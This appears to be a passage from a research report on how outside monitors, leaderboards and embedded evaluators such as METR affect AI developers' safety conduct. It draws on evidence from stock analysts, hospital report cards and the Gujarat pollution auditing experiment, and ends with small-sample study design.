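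The developer also has to lose something when a fault is found. If it loses *L*, a new monitor raises the expected loss by *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ × *L*. If *L* is the same everywhere, monitors are substitutes. But *L* may be larger at closely watched developers, because some of their monitors are regulators who can fine them or buyers who can leave. Suppose *p* is 20% and the loss is 10 at a developer with one monitor. A second monitor then adds 1.6 to the expected loss. At a developer with five monitors, a sixth adds more than that only if the loss exceeds about 24, and at a developer with 15, another adds more only if the loss exceeds about 227. Monitors can therefore be complements, but only if the loss grows quickly enough with the number of monitors to outweigh the falling chance of finding something new.

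### Analysts and well-governed companies

Irani and Oesch tested the two hypotheses in their study of company accounts. For each company, they used others in its industry to predict the normal gap between reported profit and cash received, and treated any unexplained part of the gap as a sign of poor reporting. They followed 1,179 companies, each covered by two brokers that then merged. After the mergers, the unexplained part grew by 2.5% of total assets relative to other companies, or about 12% of a standard deviation. Annual reports also became harder to read and about 2,500 words longer.

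Irani and Oesch then used four signs of weak governance to test whether the damage was smaller at companies whose shareholders could already discipline managers. The table gives the estimated effect of a merger on the accounts, with *t*-statistics in brackets.

| Sign of weak governance | Companies with the sign | Companies without it | *t*-statistic of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many of 24 rules that protect managers, for example from takeovers | 0.043 (3.0) | 0.017 (0.9) | 1.1 |
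| Many of the six most important of those rules | 0.040 (2.9) | 0.018 (0.9) | 0.9 |
| Chief executive also chairs the board | 0.033 (2.0) | 0.017 (0.8) | 0.6 |
| Two classes of shares with unequal votes | 0.031 (0.8) | 0.007 (0.5) | 0.6 |

Irani and Oesch conclude that analysts improve accounts only at poorly governed companies, which would make analysts and good governance substitutes. All four comparisons point that way, but they overlap because the six rules in the second row are among the 24 in the first.

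### Why splitting a sample can mislead

The conclusion is weaker than it looks because Irani and Oesch did not test whether the two effects differed. One effect can be clearly above zero and another not, even when they are about the same size. The last column of the table shows this test, calculated from their figures by treating the two estimates in each row as independent. No value comes near the usual threshold of 2. In the first row the difference is 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.07, so analysts may have mattered just as much at the well-governed companies.

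The same study contains an even clearer example. The effect of losing an analyst was 0.010 (*t* = 0.9) among companies that were issuing shares and 0.016 (*t* = 3.7) among the others. Irani and Oesch infer that companies that need investors' money report honestly even without analysts. But the two effects are nearly equal, and the *t*-statistics differ mainly because the second estimate is more precise.

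The way to test a difference is to estimate it directly, as an interaction effect. This adds a term to the difference-in-differences regression:

outcome = *d* × (After × Assessed) + *h* × (After × Assessed × Watched) + other terms + error.

"Watched" equals 1 for closely watched developers and 0 for the rest. The other terms allow the two groups to start at different levels and follow different trends. The effect of an assessment is *d* for a lightly watched developer and *d* + *h* for a closely watched one. If *d* is 9 points and *h* is −6, an assessment raises a lightly watched developer's safety score by 9 points and a closely watched developer's by 3. When assessments help, they are substitutes for existing scrutiny if *h* is negative and complements to it if *h* is positive.

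If half the companies are closely watched, the standard error of the interaction *h* is twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many companies as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

Another problem is that splitting companies at the median puts nearly identical companies in different groups. In the first row of the table, a company with eight protective rules counts as well governed and one with nine as poorly governed. When Irani and Oesch compared only the top and bottom quarters, the estimate for poorly governed companies grew, which supports their conclusion.

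A broker merger makes the loss of the analyst close to random, but not how well the company is governed. Poorly governed companies may, for example, be older or have fewer rivals, and either difference could explain why they react more strongly.

### Few analysts and little competition

If analysts substitute for one another, losing one should hurt most at companies that had few. Irani and Oesch also report this pattern, but their February 2013 draft seems to contain a copying error, because the estimate for companies with few analysts matches an earlier estimate for all companies to the last digit.

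Chen and colleagues, who linked lost analysts to bad acquisitions, provide better evidence. They used 46 broker closures and mergers between 2000 and 2010, with 4,320 annual observations of companies that lost coverage. They looked first at cash, because investors may value a dollar held by a company at less than a dollar if managers can easily waste it. After a company lost an analyst, investors valued its extra cash less, but the drop was significant only at companies that had few analysts before the loss, with an average of five.

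Similarly, chief executives' pay rose after an analyst left, but only at companies with few analysts or little competition in their product market. Where there were few analysts, pay also depended less on the company's performance. In a sample of 2,978 acquisitions, share prices reacted worse to a buyer's announcement after the buyer lost an analyst. This effect was significantly stronger at buyers with few analysts and little competition.

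This fits the detection model. If *p* is 20%, the fifth analyst adds 8.2 percentage points to the chance of detection and the fifteenth adds 0.9. But companies with few analysts also tend to be smaller, and small companies may react more strongly for other reasons, such as having fewer staff to check what their managers do.

Competition seems to substitute for analysts in limiting waste, because a company that overpays its chief executive has higher costs than its rivals and may lose customers to them even if nobody reports the overpayment. With public pollution ratings, however, poorly rated companies responded more where competition was strong. This may be because pollution doesn't make a company's products more expensive, so customers can punish it only if somebody tells them about it. If so, competition would replace assessors who look for waste but make those who publicise harm to outsiders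 more effective.

### When another monitor steps in

When one monitor leaves, others can also take its place. *Sophisticated investors and market efficiency* (Chen, Kelly and Wu, 2020) found that when companies lost analysts, hedge funds gathered more information about those companies, traded their shares more aggressively and earned higher returns on them. According to an earlier draft, *Information Environment, Sophisticated Investors, and Market Efficiency* (Chen, Kelly and Wu, 2017), share prices took longer to absorb news about profits after an analyst had gone, so a fund that did its own research could trade before prices adjusted. The funds' trading partly restored the accuracy that prices had lost.

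Suppose that five analysts each have a 20% chance of finding a fault, independently of one another. The chance that at least one finds it is 67%. If one analyst leaves, that chance falls to 59%, but if a hedge fund with a 10% chance of finding the fault then starts looking, it rises to 63%. A researcher who compares the chances before and after these changes will measure a drop of 4 percentage points, about half of the 8 points the analyst had contributed. Studies of lost analysts may therefore understate how much analysts matter.

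When a developer gains an assessor, other assessors could turn their attention elsewhere. For example, if a government institute with few staff sees that METR is already inside a company, it may send its own testers to other companies. Scrutiny of the first company then increases by less than METR's work adds, although its rivals may receive more.

Hedge funds stepped in because they could profit from trading the shares. They didn't need to publish what they learned, and more accurate prices don't prove that managers behaved better. Several AI developers have no publicly traded shares, so there would be less reason to expect a replacement if one of their assessors closed.

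### Which AI developers others already watch

No published measure shows how closely outsiders watch each AI developer. A rough ranking can use four sources of scrutiny: stock-market investors, government testers, legal duties and the press.

| Scrutiny in mid-2026 | Developers | Main monitors | Answered the Future of Life Institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | Anthropic, OpenAI | US and UK government testers, California and EU law, heavy press coverage | Both |
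| Close | Google DeepMind, Meta | Stock analysts and shareholders, California and EU law, heavy press coverage | Both |
| Uneven | xAI | California and EU law, heavy press coverage | No |
| Uneven | Mistral | EU law | No |
| Uneven | Alibaba | Shareholders, Chinese regulators | No |
| Uneven | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Chinese regulators | Only Z.ai |

The order within the last group is debatable, and the entries in the legal column change quickly. As recently as July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed any regulation of frontier AI.

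All four of the most closely watched developers answered the survey for the July 2026 index, compared with one of the other five. If the five that answered had been picked at random from the nine, the chance that they would include all four would have been 5 in 126, or 4%. But this result depends on counting xAI, which did not answer, as one of the less watched developers. xAI is a large American developer that the press follows closely, and if it counts as closely watched, the chance of a pattern at least this strong rises to 17%.

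The grades show a similar divide. The table compares the average scores in December 2025, from the Future of Life Institute's full report, with those in July 2026. It leaves out Mistral, which was new to the index.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 2.04 | 2.07 | +0.03 |
| xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | 1.07 | 0.72 | −0.36 |

The gap widened by 0.38 points, more than one step on the grading scale. Regression to the mean would have narrowed it. At first sight, grades seem to influence only developers that someone else is also watching, which would mean they complement other scrutiny.

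However, the institute graded all eight developers in both editions, so there are no ungraded developers for comparison. We therefore can't separate the effect of the grades from anything else that happened to the two groups. The 0.38 in the regression above is the difference in how the two groups changed, whatever the cause, while *h* is only the difference in how the grades affected them. xAI also stopped answering the survey between the two editions, and its score fell by 0.52, the second-largest drop after DeepSeek's.

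The divide is less clear where the Future of Life Institute relies less on a company's own answers. In the institute's category for current harms, Alibaba earned a C- and Meta a D-, although only Meta had answered the survey. Reviewers credited Alibaba with better benchmark results than they had expected.

#### Several explanations for the same pattern

One explanation is that ratings have more effect on companies that others are already watching. A poor grade may hurt OpenAI or Google more than it hurts DeepSeek, because regulators, business customers and investors in the United States and Europe might act on it. That would give OpenAI and Google a reason to fill in the questionnaire.

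Selection would produce the same pattern, because a developer whose managers care about safety is more likely both to invite government testers and to return a survey.

Some developers may be indifferent to this particular grader. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, and the grades of the three Chinese developers largely reflect Chinese regulation. If those three developers take their lead from the government, they may see no need to satisfy an American non-profit as well, and regulation would then be a substitute for independent assessment.

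Developers' public reactions don't show which of these explanations is right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the December 2025 grades appeared, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving its safety work, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". The other six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, did not immediately comment.

Nor does the survey refute substitution, which is a claim about how much an assessment changes a developer's conduct, and not about who cooperates. Suppose that closely watched developers end up with a safety score of 70 and the others with 30. Either of these invented histories could lie behind those scores:

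| | Without the grades | With the grades | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | | | |
| Closely watched | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| Others | 29 | 30 | 1 |
| **Substitutes** | | | |
| Closely watched | 69 | 70 | 1 |
| Others | 22 | 30 | 8 |

In the second history, the grades had the most effect on the developers that scored worst. Those developers might still have ignored the survey, since a company can quietly fix an embarrassing weakness without replying to the people who exposed it.

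The number of monitors is also a poor guide to how much they can detect. Stanford HAI reports that government-backed safety institutes have spread to more countries, but also that leading developers are disclosing less. If the number of monitors doubles from five to ten while each one's chance of finding a fault halves from 20% to 10%, the overall chance of detection falls from 67% to 65%.

### Whether competition can discipline safety

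If competition hurts firms that sell unsafe products as it hurts wasteful ones, assessors may add little in a competitive market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model in which one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for extra safety training.

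An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost that safety training cannot remove, and *b* is the cost that it can reduce. The agency invests *k* in safety training, and the developer invests *n*. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general training suits the agency's work less well than the agency's own data. β sets how quickly more training reduces accidents.

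Each agency aims for a target amount of safety training, *T*, and pays only for what the developer has not already provided:

*k* = *T* − *n*^ρ, or zero if the developer has already reached the target.

If the target is 100 and the developer's work is worth 30, the agency adds 70. If the developer raises its contribution to 60, the agency cuts its own to 40, and the model is no safer. The total rises only if the developer contributes more than 100. So a researcher who saw a developer spend more on safety after an audit would need to check whether its customers had started spending less.

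Competition affects the target in two ways. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The extra business helps the agency but not the industry as a whole, so agencies invest more than would maximise their combined profits. With five agencies selling fairly similar trips (0.5 on a scale from 0, unrelated, to 1, identical) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put the target 53% above that level. But competition also reduces profits, so each agency gains less from each improvement. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by 17%. The developer may make up for this, because one investment in its model now benefits more customers.

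The developer's incentive is weaker. In the basic model, the agencies bear the cost of accidents, and the developer benefits from safety only because it can charge them more for a safer model. It has to share that gain with each agency in negotiations, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. When Tsoy adds rival developers, their fees fall but their safety investment stays the same. The pressure comes from competition among the businesses that use AI models rather than among AI developers.

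The model also implies that outside scrutiny is redundant when competition already produces the level of safety it would require. If competition leads agencies to aim for a safety level of 100, a rule requiring each agency's chatbot to reach 80 changes nothing. A requirement of 120 would raise investment, though a very strict one could lead agencies to stop using the AI model.

That conclusion depends on agencies knowing how often each chatbot fails. In practice, an agency may not be able to find this out before it signs a contract. A published test could help it choose, and competition would then make the test more influential. Tsoy does not model this and assumes that audits work perfectly.

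Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, to which the comparison with waste doesn't apply. A travel agency loses nothing if the AI model behind its chatbot helps a criminal attack a hospital, and its rivals gain no advantage by choosing a safer model. Competition therefore can't replace an assessor for these risks. An assessor that finds such a risk may still need a government or an insurer to make ignoring it expensive.

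## How gaming and the assessor's dependence weaken an assessment

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for the hospitals and surgeons that performed heart bypass operations. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that New York's death rate for the operation, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Surgeons may have become more skilful, but they may also have turned away patients who looked likely to die. Doing so could lower even the adjusted rate, because a surgeon examining a patient can notice signs of frailty that the state's adjustment leaves out.

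In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether surgery had become more skilful or hospitals were turning away the sickest patients. They used the records of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, as well as the patients who had bypass surgery. Hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack, so more skilful surgery should have helped heart-attack patients as a group, while turning away the sickest would have improved only the published figures.

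The evidence suggested that surgeons were selecting healthier patients. Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier than those in other states, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before. Surgeons operated on more heart-attack patients, but mostly on the healthier ones. The cost of treating heart-attack patients rose, and the sicker ones fared worse. The report cards did help match patients to suitable hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they would miss any change in surgeons' behavior once they were used to the cards.

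A developer can choose which model an assessor sees, much as a surgeon can choose patients. The equivalent of the heart-attack patients would be every model the company runs, including those only its staff use. The table shows how a researcher could use this comparison and two others to check whether a better score reflects a real improvement.

| Comparison | Likely if the developer improved | Likely if it gamed the score |
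|---|---|---|
| Measured and unmeasured outcomes | Incidents become rarer across all its models | Only the models that the assessor tests become safer |
| Public and withheld test items | Scores rise on both | Scores rise mainly on the public items |
| Disclosure and conduct | Internal records show that staff follow the new policy | The policy is new, but launches go ahead as before |

A mismatch doesn't prove that a developer cheated. The developer may have fixed the measured problem first and not yet reached the others, or the withheld items may be harder. The comparisons also can't show whether the assessor rewards the right thing. For example, boards that rewrote pay plans to please proxy advisers really did change what they paid, so they would have passed all three comparisons.

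### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows a user two anonymous models' answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place. But the version that ranked second was an experimental one tuned to please people in conversation, and Meta had released a different version for download. When the leaderboard's operator tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. The operator tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

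*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. A few large developers could test many variants this way, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. In the study's simulations, testing 20 variants instead of one raised a developer's expected best score by about 50 points.

Part of such a gain can be luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score contains a random error of about 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart. But if the variants differ in quality, choosing the most popular one may give users a better product. A researcher can separate luck from quality by scoring the chosen variant using only votes collected after its release.

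Leaderboards can also influence how developers train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test how much the data helped, the researchers trained versions of a model on different amounts of it. With more of the data, the model's win rate on a test resembling the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on a test of general knowledge did not improve. A developer that spends its research budget this way will raise its models' leaderboard rankings without improving them much in other areas.

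The operator replied that any developer could test models privately, and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. It saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't try, and it disputed some of the study's figures, including the share of open models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard and so had a reason to object to its rules. However, the operator did not deny that developers could test many variants and publish only the best, which is enough to inflate a score even if the same rules apply to everyone.

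The leaderboard began as an academic project, but a company called Arena now runs it and sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks.

### A simulation of secret test questions

If developers train their models to answer published questions, an assessor can keep some questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to explore how developers and their customers might respond. One of the researchers, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

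The simulation contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. In some runs, language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders, for example by acting as a company's strategy team. In others, every participant follows fixed rules. The evaluator publishes scores, which influence which developers customers buy from and funders support. Safety incidents also drive customers away and can lead the regulator to intervene.

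Each developer divides its training budget between three purposes:

- Research improves the skills that the developer believes benchmarks and customers value.
- Safety work makes the model safer and incidents less likely.
- Product work helps the developer understand what customers need, and makes it harder for them to switch to a rival.

Budget changes take effect gradually because the simulation uses each developer's average budget over three rounds. In one run, developers put roughly 10% to 44% of their budgets into safety.

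For each benchmark, the simulation calculates

gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark.

A positive gap means the score overstates what customers get. Gaps appear because the benchmarks as a group give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, so a developer that follows the scores builds a model with the wrong mix of skills for its customers.

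When the evaluator withheld all its test items, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on the three that tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, it narrowed on nine. The withheld items measured a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones, and the gap widened where the new mix gave more weight to skills in which developers were already strong. The researchers did not test whether this happens with any real secret test.

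Suppose a model scores 50 for medical knowledge and 80 for reasoning. It would score 60.5 on a public clinical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, and 65 on a secret version that weights them equally. The score rises even though the model is no better at medicine, because the secret version weights reasoning more heavily, and developers had already concentrated their effort there.

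Dave and colleagues also ran a version of the simulation in which the secret items measured exactly the same skills as the public ones. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same models differently, so withholding items hardly changed what developers built. Secret items may have a larger effect in practice, because the simulation does not separately represent a model that has memorised individual questions.

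#### When developers pay the evaluator

In a smaller comparison, the evaluator became a business that let developers pay to enter several versions of a model each month and keep the best score. Developers that paid also got early information about how new benchmarks worked. Dave and colleagues name Arena as one of the real leaderboards where this question arises.

In two runs of the simulation with language models under these conditions, a fictional developer called Apex gained 7 and 9 percentage points of market share compared with matching runs in which the evaluator had no such business. The share of its budget that Apex spent on safety fell by about 2 points in both. Average safety spending across the six developers fell by about 1 point, and scores slightly overstated what customers got. Apex seems to have gained because it was well placed to use the extra submissions, regardless of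 its approach to safety.

Two runs are far too few to establish an effect, and even the direction of some results depends on how the simulation works. The market became less concentrated when language models made the decisions and more concentrated in 30 runs with fixed rules, although the latter result could easily be chance. The comparison also removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which maximized the effect of extra submissions.

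The researchers offer all these results as hypotheses for others to test and say that the simulation doesn't predict any real market. They themselves chose the benchmarks' weights and decided what satisfies customers. If customers cared mainly about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks would switch between narrowing and widening. The simulation therefore gives a leaderboard's operator a reason to check what its secret items measure, but it doesn't estimate how much good those items do.

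### Auditors who depended on the factories they audited

Much better evidence about dependence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must have their pollution audited every year. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

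The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with three main changes. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The other factories kept the old system.

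Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory had not hired them. The old system therefore led people capable of accurate work to produce false reports, and did not merely attract dishonest auditors.

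Factories under the new system, whose auditors told the truth more often, also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator could close a factory and tended to save its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so these factories had the most to fear from accurate reports. Because the researchers measured pollution themselves, they could compare the factories' disclosures with their conduct, which few studies of AI developers have been able to do.

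An auditor has a financial reason to be lenient if

*W* > *p* × *L*,

where *W* is the value of future work that an honest report would lose, *p* the chance that somebody checks the audit and *L* what the auditor loses if caught. The new system reduced *W*, because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. It also raised *p* by sending engineers to check. Since the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

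AI evaluators may depend on developers even if they charge nothing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies fund METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR can't examine unreleased models unless a developer gives it access. For METR, *W* consists mostly of future access, which refusing payment doesn't reduce.

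### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised that outside evaluators would be free to publish their findings. Two people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic seems to have softened its position within days, and it announced its agreement with METR on October 15.

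The table compares that agreement with OpenAI's November programme. Details of Anthropic's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Details of OpenAI's terms come mainly from Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements, and from Mother Jones.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
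|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Varies by task, and can include unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and source code |
| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none |
| Approval of staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | In many cases, OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and chooses which employees they meet |
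| Redaction | Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information that it defined in advance, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to use what employees say, unless it can establish the same fact independently |

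If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That is better than saying nothing, but readers would still not learn what the employee said. METR has more freedom than the table suggests, because it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected.

METR's terms with Anthropic don't apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. The company has three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level while it reviews part of a risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

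Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has an obvious financial interest in the relationship. The two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Other relationships can be hard to judge from outside. Mowshowitz repeats a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

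#### The critics' case

Critics say that OpenAI's programme does not provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that interviews help outsiders find what they have overlooked. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that managers ignored a warning may therefore say nothing.

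OpenAI acknowledged in its own announcement that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the assessors examine.

METR's account of an earlier project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, supports part of the critics' case. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR internal models and private information about how they used AI. None of them had the right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn any time before approving the release of its private information, and METR would not have told the public.

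METR says that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced this arrangement and other decisions. It objected only to fairly serious redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and disclosed these compromises voluntarily. Less open evaluators may make the same compromises without disclosing them.

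If developers can withdraw from an assessment silently, readers may think developers are doing better than they are, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose that ten developers agree to an assessment and four would receive bad reports. If two of those four withdraw, readers see eight reports, of which two, or 25%, are bad. Without the withdrawals, the share would have been 40%.

Fear of losing access can also affect an investigation after an incident. The Indian Express reports that when METR and Redwood Research edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face breach, they considered the risk that it would deter developers from inviting outsiders.

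#### The companies' reasons

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic points out that criminals could use some of what evaluators see, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. An evaluator that works for several rivals could also carry secrets between them, even unintentionally. Anthropic cites this risk as its reason for withholding model architecture from METR. Clubic reports, however, that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

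Anthropic also wants to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. This could prevent honest mistakes, but a right to comment would do that too. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It had previously described its outside tests as open-ended work in which assessors use their own methods.

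Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its risks than outsiders do. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement if it dislikes their conclusions, while Anthropic invited METR and, as far as outsiders know, could decline to invite it again.

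The record so far gives some reason for optimism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about how much AI was accelerating its research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the employee survey Anthropic had relied on, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. In November, another METR report on the same subject alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

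METR's criticism did not end its relationship with Anthropic. But Anthropic had publicly promised independent evaluation, and dropping METR would have been embarrassing. A less prominent evaluator, or one whose work drew less public interest, might have been dropped.

### Which terms matter most

The Gujarat experiment suggests paying most attention to who selects the assessor and whether anyone checks the work. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, choose their own evaluators, and neither agreement provides for an outsider to repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests. A public body could assign assessors from an approved list, pay those that need payment, and have a second team check some of the results. Assigning assessors at random would be difficult at first because so few organisations can do this work.

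The next most important protection is probably the evaluator's right to publish without the developer's approval. Without it, a developer can suppress unfavourable reports and promote the rest. The right should also cover assessments that end early, since a developer could otherwise avoid a bad report by withdrawing. Evaluators don't need to publish everything they learn. If they can say which conclusions a redaction weakened, readers can at least give those conclusions less weight.

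No direct evidence shows whether private interviews or access to internal messages make an assessment more accurate. There is still good reason to want them, because an assessor who meets only pre-approved employees will probably hear less about managers' mistakes. In October METR called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, had already proposed minimum conditions in 2025 that cover access to models, payments that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest.

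These standards draw on experience and common sense, and nobody has compared evaluations that follow them with evaluations that don't. It is also uncertain how far the Gujarat results apply to AI. An engineer can remeasure a factory's emissions and show that an auditor lied, but two honest assessors may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Repeating the tests could reveal careless work without settling that disagreement.

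Developers have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could also weaken assessments by leaving each company with less experienced assessors and fewer comparisons between developers. No study has measured this trade-off or tested whether evaluators who spend months beside a developer's employees become more sympathetic to them. That could happen even if the evaluators take no money and keep full control of what they publish.

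## Designing a study with only a handful of developers

The studies of stock analysts followed hundreds or thousands of companies, while a study of leading AI developers would have about nine. The usual threshold for a *t*-statistic, about 2, depends on having enough companies for their individual luck to average out, which often doesn't happen with nine developers.

Suppose an assessor reports on one developer, whose safety score then rises by 10 points. With only one assessed company, the researcher can't tell how much such changes vary by chance. Scoring the developer monthly instead of yearly doesn't solve this, because it adds no companies. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent statistical research, every available method for such small samples requires extra assumptions that may be strong. The best way to justify them is to choose the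 assessed developers at random.

### Drawing developers at random

Suppose an assessor has enough staff to write detailed public reports on three of nine developers. It picks the three at random, and a year later it scores all nine on the same questions as before. There are 84 possible draws, all equally likely. In this example, the assessor drew A, B and D.

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
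|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three developers with reports improved by 7 points on average and the other six by 2, a difference of 5. A permutation test shows how often the draw alone would produce a difference that large. If the reports had no effect on any developer, each score would have changed by the same amount whichever developers were drawn, so the researcher can work out the difference for each of the other 83 possible draws. Only one of them, the draw of A, B and C, gives a larger difference than the real draw. Counting the real draw, two of the 84 give a difference of at least 5, so the *p*-value is 2/84, or 0.024.

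The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/84, about 0.012, which the study would have reached if the assessor had drawn A, B and C. These values are one-sided, meaning they count only differences in the direction the researcher predicted beforehand. If the assessor reports on one developer, there are only nine possible draws, so even a very large improvement gives a *p*-value of 1/9, or about 0.11, which would persuade few sceptics. The audit of face-analysis software had a similar weakness, because it named three of the five companies that the researchers later compared. There are ten ways to choose three companies from five, so the audit could not have produced a *p*-value below 0.1 even if the researchers had chosen at random.

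Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, found that a related test performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. But each of his groups has many observations, whereas a developer may get only two grades a year.

The study will produce a *p*-value below 0.05 only if the real draw is among the four most favourable of the 84. By a rough calculation, if scores typically vary by 5 points for other reasons and the reports add 5 points, it would reach that threshold only about a third of the time. The reports would have to add about 10 points for it to do so four times out of five. A *p*-value above 0.05 would therefore be weak evidence that reports don't work. A lower one would show only that the reports affected at least one developer, possibly just one that responded strongly.

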